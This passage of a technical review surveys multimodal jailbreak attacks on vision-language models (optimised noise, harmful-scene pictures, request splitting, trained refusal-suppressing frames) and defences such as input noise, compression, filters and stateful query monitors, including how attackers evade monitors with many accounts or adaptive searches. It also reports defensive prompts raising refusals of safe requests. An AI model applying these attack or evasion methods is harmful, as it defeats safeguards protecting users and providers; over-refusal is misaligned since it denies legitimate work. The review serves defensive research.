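Li and colleagues tested how much the picture and the noise each contribute to TA-SPA on MiniGPT-4. The attack succeeded on 45% of requests with the unaltered picture, 46% with random noise added, and 60% with optimised noise. (They call the 60% an average over three benchmarks, but their main results for this model average 70.3%, and 60.0% is the figure for MM-SafetyBench alone.) The optimised noise therefore added 15 points to the unaltered picture's success rate, which was already three quarters of the full attack's. On the commercial models,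 TA-SPA's success rate was on average only 2.9 points higher than that of IDEATOR, which uses generated pictures and no pixel optimisation.

The exact rates also depend on the judge. When Li and colleagues had other judges grade the replies to TA-SPA, the success rate was 77% by majority vote of five volunteers, 68% with DeepSeek as judge and 65% with Qwen3.

### Ordinary scenes

If visible content matters more than noise, an ordinary picture might move the safety boundary without any optimisation. Wu and colleagues tested this with pictures of scenes that fit the requested task but contain no instructions. For 50 requests, they compared the text alone with the same text paired with each of three kinds of picture.

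| Input | Qwen3-VL-8B | LLaVA-1.5-13B |
|---|---|---|
| Original request, no image | 4% | 50% |
| Reworded request, no image | 0% | 44% |
| Reworded, one related object | 40% | 88% |
| Reworded, several related objects | 66% | 86% |
| Reworded, coherent scene | 76% | 86% |

Wu and colleagues' results support the conclusion that relevant objects in the picture make compliance more likely. They give weaker support to the paper's own, more complex explanation, which attributes the failures to scenes as a whole. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the difference between several objects and a coherent scene was not significant (p = 0.267), and on LLaVA the three kinds of picture had nearly the same effect. None of the conditions used a blank or unrelated picture, so the experiment does not separate the effect of relevant content from the effect of including any image at all.

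The reworded questions rely on information in the picture, which could explain why the text alone so rarely got a harmful answer. That dependence can't explain the whole effect on Qwen3-VL-8B, because that model also refused 96% of the original requests, which were complete without a picture.

The full benchmark has 400 image-question pairs and includes three commercial models, none of them a flagship. Success rates were 34.5% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 58.5% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 31.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A pair counted as a success if any of three attempts worked, so the average rate for a single attempt on GPT-5.6 Luna could be as low as 11.5%.

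Failure rates varied widely with the subject of the request. Malware accounts for 110 of the 400 pairs, and GPT-5.6 Luna failed on 90 of these (81.8%). It failed on 48 of the other 290 pairs (16.6%). Outside malware, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 14.1% of pairs and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite on 44.8%. A model's overall failure rate therefore depends on the mix of requests as well as on the model.

GPT-4o-mini judged the replies. It agreed with the majority of three human raters on 94% of 50 sampled replies, all from InternVL3.5-8B. Its error rate could differ on the commercial models' replies, which tended to be detailed and relevant but to score low for harm.

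Wu and colleagues also built a full attack that divides a request into parts, pairs each part with a generated scene, and has another model combine the replies. It succeeded on 70.2% of MM-SafetyBench requests with GPT-5.6 Luna, 97.9% with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 65.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5. In a smaller test on four models, removing the scenes lowered the average success rate from 95.0% to 30.5%. When the combining model received no useful replies from the target, the rate was 8%, so most of the harmful content came from the target. These rates are for the whole procedure, which uses many queries per request. A defence test on 50 requests used 398 scenes, or about eight per request, and each request had three attempts. Filters that checked the text or the pictures separately stopped only some of the inputs.

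### Earlier tool use

Earlier events in a conversation can make a model stricter. Some models can call image tools, for example to mark a region of a picture, and use the result in their reasoning. In *When Think-with-Image Meets Safety*, Tian, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models complete a harmless visual task with such a tool, then gave them one of 202 harmful image-text requests from MM-SafetyBench. The attack success rate on Qwen3-VL-235B fell from 36.1% to 23.8%. It fell on all seven open models in the main comparison, with relative reductions ranging from 17% (Llama-4-Scout) to 52% (Gemma-3-12B).

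Calling the tool and receiving a picture seems to make Qwen3-VL-235B more cautious, whatever the picture shows. When Tian and colleagues replaced the returned picture, the attack success rate was 24.8% with a harmless picture, 26.2% with an unsafe-looking one and 25.7% with white or random pixels. When the earlier turn contained only text, the rate was 35.6% or 38.1%, about the same as with no earlier turn.

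In a black-box search, the model can therefore refuse or comply with the same image and prompt depending on the conversation before them. In these experiments, the model always used tools before the harmful request and on a different picture. A product that uses tools on the attacker's own picture could behave differently.

### Trained picture frames

Bissenali and colleagues shrink the user's photograph slightly and surround it with a trained border that covers about 23% of the image. To train it, they find a direction in the model's activations associated with refusal, then adjust the border's pixels until the activations resemble those the model would have with that direction removed. A single border works with new photographs and requests.

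Across nine open vision-language models, the frames raised the average StrongREJECT score from 0.05 to 0.39. On three of these models, the share of harmful replies to JailbreakBench requests rose from 5.3% to 52.3%. A frame aimed at an agreeable opening instead of the internal direction reached 35.3%, although it did better on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Pixel patterns without visible meaning clearly work on recent models here, but the attack requires access that outsiders to a closed service lack, and Bissenali and colleagues state that it does not apply to closed models served through an interface.

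The three findings thus require different access:

| Finding | To produce the effect | To study its cause |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant scenes weaken refusal | ordinary image and text input | activations of two open models |
| Earlier image-tool use strengthens refusal | ordinary input and an image tool | activations of Qwen3-VL-8B |
| Trained frames weaken refusal | weights to train the frame, ordinary input to use it | weights and activations |

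### What OpenAI publishes about image inputs

Developers can test their own models with far more access than outsiders have, but their published results can be hard to compare with those in attack papers. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on forbidden requests that combine text and images and measured how often its responses were safe. It reports that Astra generally improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a decline in the hate category was not statistically significant.

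OpenAI's description of the image test does not state how many attempts each request received, what graded the responses or whether production filters were on. Its description of the jailbreak tests is more specific about filters and attempts. The image test measures how the model handles a set of forbidden requests, and OpenAI does not describe it as a search that adapts to the model's replies. Even if the model scores well, an attacker who keeps trying could have a much higher success rate.

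In the earlier card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported checking the image test's apparent self-harm failures by hand and finding false positives caused by the grader. It concluded that the model met its requirements for launch and planned to fix the grader later. Such errors make a model look less safe than it is. Finding unsafe replies that the grader passed would require reading the apparent successes as well.

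## Detecting and limiting repeated queries

If a model answers a forbidden request unsafely one time in ten, someone who can keep asking will usually get an unsafe answer. Providers therefore need to defend against repeated queries as well as single requests. They can make responses less informative or less reliable, make unsafe responses rarer, limit the number of queries, or try to recognise an attack by the similarity of its queries.

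### Less informative responses

The simplest measure is to withhold token probabilities, which stops ZO-SPSA and Zer0-Jack in their published form. A provider that still wants to offer probabilities can truncate them or add noise, as *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) suggests for image classifiers. Both approaches also disadvantage honest developers who use the probabilities to judge how sure a model is of its answer.

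Short, uniform refusals also give an attacker less information to guide the search than refusals that state reasons, but an honest user who receives one for a harmless question doesn't learn how to rephrase it.

One-bit feedback can be enough for an automated search to get past a filter. In *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) ran two automated text attacks against a filter that revealed only whether it had blocked each query. Both got more than three quarters of 35 harmful requests past the filter, one with a budget of 9,600 queries per request and the other with 250,000. A search needs more queries when it gets less feedback, but a determined attacker could still send this many.

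### Less reliable responses

A provider can also add fresh random noise to every picture before the model processes it. In the bicycle problem, the attacker compares f(x + hu) with f(x − hu) to find the slope of f along u. If the provider adds νv₁ to the first picture and νv₂ to the second, where v₁ and v₂ are lists of normally distributed random numbers and ν is the strength of the noise, the difference for small changes becomes

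2h(∇f·u) + ν∇f·(v₁ − v₂).

The attacker wants the first term. If u is also normally distributed, the second term is typically ν/(√2 · h) times as large. The measured slope then has the wrong sign about 20% of the time with ν = h, and about 46% of the time, close to chance, with ν = 10h. The same noise may hardly change the answer, which is all an honest user needs.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, show in theory and in experiments on image classifiers that the defence's effectiveness depends largely on ν/h, the ratio of the size of the added noise to the size of the attacker's probes. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (2021) proposes small noise as a sufficient defence, but in one of Qin and colleagues' tests, noise of the same size as the probes stopped almost no attacks. Larger probes overcome more noise but measure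 the local slope less accurately.

The table shows their results for an ImageNet classifier, with up to 10,000 queries per attack. NES is the gradient-estimating attack of Ilyas and colleagues. Adversarial training means training the classifier on images that an attack has altered.

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary images | NES fails | Square Attack fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 0% | 0% |
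| Random noise | 73.0% | 24.5% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial training | 61.6% | 72.4% | 15.9% |
| Adversarial training and stronger noise | 58.15% | 86.4% | 38.6% |

Noise alone barely lowers accuracy, but it stops only a minority of these attacks. The strongest combination lowers accuracy by almost 17 points, and Square Attack still succeeds more than 60% of the time. An attacker can remove some of the noise by averaging repeated replies, but this uses up queries. In a separate test with a fixed limit of 10,000 queries, averaging ten replies lowered Square Attack's failure rate from 35.3% to 17.1% but slightly raised that of NES, which had fewer steps left.

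Added noise may make less difference against an attacker who reads only sampled text, because the replies are already noisy. It could even help an attacker who needs only one success, because the noise turns a picture into a new variation each time it is resubmitted.

Fixed transformations such as compression mainly affect images prepared elsewhere. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), light JPEG compression cut the success rate of optimised images against Qwen-VL from 92% of requests to 6%, and shrinking the images by a tenth cut it to 10%. Mild random noise left the rate at 91%.

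Resizing is less effective against other patterns. *PrivMark* (2026) adds a protective pattern to photographs so that models refuse to reveal private details. On LLaVA-1.5, the same reduction in size barely changed the refusal rate (72.7% to 71.2%). Light compression lowered it to 44.8%, and heavy compression to 23.7%, with visible damage to the picture. Compression also consistently weakened the attack in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026), while random resizing and small rotations gave limited protection. On this evidence, compression is the better choice, although the frames trained by Bissenali and colleagues show that some patterns can survive it.

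### Rarer unsafe responses

Filters and safety training reduce p, the probability of an unsafe response. In the earlier example of a full system, p was 0.1 with an output filter that missed a quarter of unsafe responses. If the filter missed only 5%, p would fall to 0.02. The chance of at least one unsafe response in ten independent attempts would fall from 65% to 18%, but in 100 attempts it would still be 87%. Better filters therefore work best alongside a limit on the number of attempts.

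An image filter can check for traces of optimisation. *DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) combines two scores. The first uses the Fourier transform to separate a picture's coarse patterns from its fine detail, then measures the balance between them and how evenly the picture's content spreads over all frequencies. For the second, the filter masks random parts of the picture and compares the resulting shift in the vision encoder's output with the average shift for a few known malicious images. The filter classifies a picture as malicious if the weighted total of its scores passes a threshold. Such a filter has little to detect in the ordinary scenes of Wu and colleagues, which weaken refusal through their content. A filter that checks the finished reply does not depend on how the attacker obtained it.

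A detector can also examine the model's internal activations. *SALLIE* (Azov, Rivlin and Shtar, 2026) compares them with those of stored examples, using the same method for text and image attacks. Some settings carried over between models, but those needed for a chosen balance of detections and false alarms depended on the model, the type of input and the data, so a provider would have to recalibrate the detector for each new model.

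Other defences change how the model generates its reply. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) describes one that adds benign material to the context when an input looks risky. On Qwen3-VL-2B, the defence lowered the success rate of the FigStep attack from 28.0% to 10.5%, and the model's score on ordinary tasks fell only from 59.2 to 58.9.

Developers can also search for attacks themselves and train the model on those that succeed. In *Co-Evolutionary Multi-Modal Alignment via Structured Adversarial Evolution*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) use an attacking model to rewrite prompts over several generations and collect those that work. They then train the target to refuse these prompts, mixing in harmless conversations to limit over-refusal, and repeat the process with the updated target. The table gives results for Qwen3-VL-8B on types of attack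 left out of training.

| Defence | Attack success | Refusal of safe requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.90% | 2.5% |
| Defensive system prompt | 2.50% | 20.0% |
| Training on fixed attacks | 7.69% | 0% |
| Training on fixed attacks, with the prompt | 1.25% | 40.0% |
| Training on evolved attacks | 2.53% | 0% |
| Training on evolved attacks, with the prompt | 1.25% | 7.5% |

The percentages are consistent with tests of about 80 attacks and 40 safe requests. At those sizes, the advantage of evolved over fixed attacks is about two successes against six, which could be chance. When both use the defensive prompt, the difference in refusals is three against 16, which is less likely to be chance.

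Shi and colleagues kept every image fixed and evolved only the text, so their training doesn't address searches over pixels. *E²AT* (2025) describes adversarial training on images and text together, and reports no successful attacks on a version of LLaVA in one category of MM-SafetyBench, hate speech.

### Limits on queries and accounts

Rate limits slow long searches far more than short ones. With a limit of 1,000 image queries a day, a search that needs 100,000 evaluations takes 100 days, Best-of-N's 7,200 tries take just over a week, and IDEATOR's 21 attempts fit into one day. A limit low enough to stop IDEATOR would also stop many honest users, and an attacker with ten accounts can divide the waiting time by ten.

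Closing accounts makes an attack more expensive if each new account requires a payment card or a phone number. But the provider first has to identify the attacker's accounts, which is hard because each query may look harmless on its own. A stateful defence is meant to solve this problem by judging each query against earlier ones.

### Recognising a search on an image classifier

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed keeping a history of each user's queries. A neural network converts every picture into a vector, and is trained to produce similar vectors for a picture and its slightly rotated, shifted or brightened copies. The detector finds the 50 earlier vectors closest to the new one and flags the query if their average distance from it is below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary training pictures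 would be flagged. After a detection, the provider closes the account and clears its history.

The Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries on average and triggered 288 detections, while a label-only version of NES needed 325,200 and triggered 6,377. Both attacks were detected once every 51 queries, the fastest rate the design allows, because each new history must contain 50 queries before detection is possible. An attacker who could keep opening accounts still succeeded every time with either attack.

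Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compare each query with those of all users, which requires a much faster comparison. Blacklight works in these steps:

1. Round the colour values coarsely, so that tiny changes disappear.
2. Lay the values out in one long row and take every run of, say, 50 neighbouring values.
3. Apply a hash function, which converts each run into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same run.
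4. Keep 50 of these numbers as the picture's fingerprint, using a fixed rule.
5. Flag the picture if its fingerprint shares more than 25 numbers with any earlier one.

Two nearly identical pictures share most of their runs, so their fingerprints overlap heavily. Comparing one picture directly with a million others took 23 minutes on a server, while searching 100,000 fingerprints took a few milliseconds. With fingerprints, the provider also doesn't need to store users' pictures.

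Li and colleagues tested five attacks on four image tasks. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within seven queries, with false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures. When it rejected each flagged query, no attack finished within 100,000 queries. The researchers chose to reject queries instead of closing accounts because attackers can switch accounts, and because a false alarm then denies an honest user only one answer. In their tests, the 2019 detector flagged fewer than 2% of attack queries, as its rate of one in 51 implies, and between 78% and 100% of persistent attacks succeeded against it. Sabolić and colleagues note that later adaptive attacks broke both defences.

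Neither detector can recognise an attack prepared on a surrogate model and sent only once. Both can also mistake harmless pictures for an attacker's search. Lee and colleagues give the example of nearly identical frames from a security camera. They add a second check for whether the classifier's confidences are related over time, as happens when each query depends on earlier results. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) likewise recommends judging sequences of queries, because two harmless pictures may resemble each other by chance.

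### Grouping requests to a language model

Repeated queries are harder to detect in text because an attacker can reword a request completely. Honest users also send many similar requests, so similarity alone is weak evidence of an attack. A language-model defence therefore has to compare the meanings of requests and then judge what a group of them is for.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for detecting cyberattacks that spread one task over many accounts. An ordinary monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. An embedding model converts the request into a vector, and the system adds it to the group with the closest average vector or starts a new group. When a group accumulates enough suspicious requests, another language model reads a selection of them together. The system adds negligible delay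 to about 99% of traffic.

When harmless conversations outnumbered hostile ones ten to one, the system caught 81% to 87% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. At 100 to one, it raised false alarms on 4.3% of harmless conversations when set to catch 85% of attacks, compared with 9.0% for the ordinary monitor at the same catch rate.

Sabolić and colleagues adapted this design to stop jailbreak searches. GPT-5.6 Luna judged each query, and GPT-5.6 Terra judged each group once it contained five queries. If Terra judged a group hostile, the defence blocked every later query assigned to it. The attacker then received only refusals, so even the one-bit feedback stopped being useful.

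On 35 requests, grouping cut the success rate of Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a search designed for one-bit feedback, from 77% to 0%, and that of PAIR from 80% to 9%. Attacks that the researchers adapted to the defence again had high success rates.

These results cover text only, and an attack counts as successful if the harmful request passed the filters, regardless of how a model would have answered. The success rates also come from runs without ordinary traffic, and adding it would make the groups harder to judge. In a separate test on ordinary traffic, the grouping defence blocked 3.5% of harmless queries, compared with 0.35% for the filter alone.

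### When the query is a picture and a prompt

A defence for multimodal models would have to compare image-prompt pairs. A search over pixels produces nearly identical images, which a fingerprint can detect, but IDEATOR generates a new image for each attempt, so its images may have few pixels in common. VERA-V changes the image but keeps the accompanying prompt, while ZO-SPSA's finished image can be used with any number of prompts.

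Matching only the picture or only the prompt would flag many honest users. A student may ask 20 questions about one diagram, and thousands of people may use the same words to ask for a description of their own photographs. The defence would need a fingerprint of the picture, a vector for the meaning of the prompt, and a third representation of the combined request. If a user asks for item 2 on a card in the picture, only the third would contain the request, and only if the system had read the card.

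A multimodal model could summarise the combined request in a sentence, and an embedding model could then convert that sentence into a vector to produce this third representation. Sabolić and colleagues tested a text version, which grouped queries if their wording, their summaries or the filter's internal representations of them were similar. It also held the unmodified Boundary Point Jailbreaking to 0% success. *DefenSee* (2025) already compares image-text pairs with stored malicious and benign examples, but these come from a small prepared collection rather than recent traffic.

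Adding more comparisons also adds false alarms. If three comparisons each flag 0.1% of harmless queries and one match is enough to flag a query, up to 0.3% of harmless queries could be flagged. Requiring all three to match would reduce false alarms but miss searches that completely change one part of the query. Blacklight was tested only on images, and Sabolić and colleagues tested only text, so we can't tell from these tests how a joint system would perform on real multimodal traffic.

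### One million queries

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many mistakes when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million queries, of which 100 are hostile. A detector that catches 90% of hostile queries and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones raises

0.9 × 100 = 90 true alarms and 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

Only about 8% of the alarms are correct. At the 3.5% false-alarm rate that Sabolić and colleagues measured, the detector would raise about 35,000 false alarms, and one alarm in 390 would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could flag only about one harmless query in 11,000.

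A second check can reduce false alarms. If the first detector raises 90 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, a second check that confirms 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones leaves 81 true and about ten false. This works only if the second check doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes. For example, a camera that sends thousands of similar frames could trigger false alarms in both detectors if both rely on similarity.

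The acceptable error rate depends on what the provider does after an alarm. Rejecting 1,000 harmless queries in a million is a nuisance, but closing the accounts that sent them could cut off hundreds of customers. A provider could reject queries automatically but have a person review a group of queries before closing any account.

### Researchers who send the same queries

Some apparent attackers are safety researchers, who have to send harmful requests repeatedly to measure a success rate. Six people testing the monitor built by Brown and colleagues made more than 100,000 attacks over two months, using 1,159 user identities. A public service that detected this pattern would have good reason to block it. Cui and colleagues left the most harmful requests out of their tests on commercial models, partly to avoid being blocked.

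Some developers run bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting failures. Anthropic ran one for its Constitutional Classifiers, filters trained to block jailbreaks. According to Sabolić and colleagues, no participant found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many requests. Such a programme gives researchers permission to attack, but the developer chooses the target and the rules.

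A developer can also give researchers a separate copy of the system. Brown and colleagues gave their testers isolated spaces where they could reset the monitor's history without affecting the shared system. This keeps test queries from being grouped with honest users' requests and lets researchers study the monitor itself. Sabolić and colleagues did not need a developer's permission because they built their own defence from general-purpose models and public conversations, but their results may not carry over to the defences that companies use.

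Exempting a researcher's account from the monitor would be simpler, but the researcher would then measure the success rate against only the model and its remaining filters. An ordinary customer who sent the same queries would also face the monitor.
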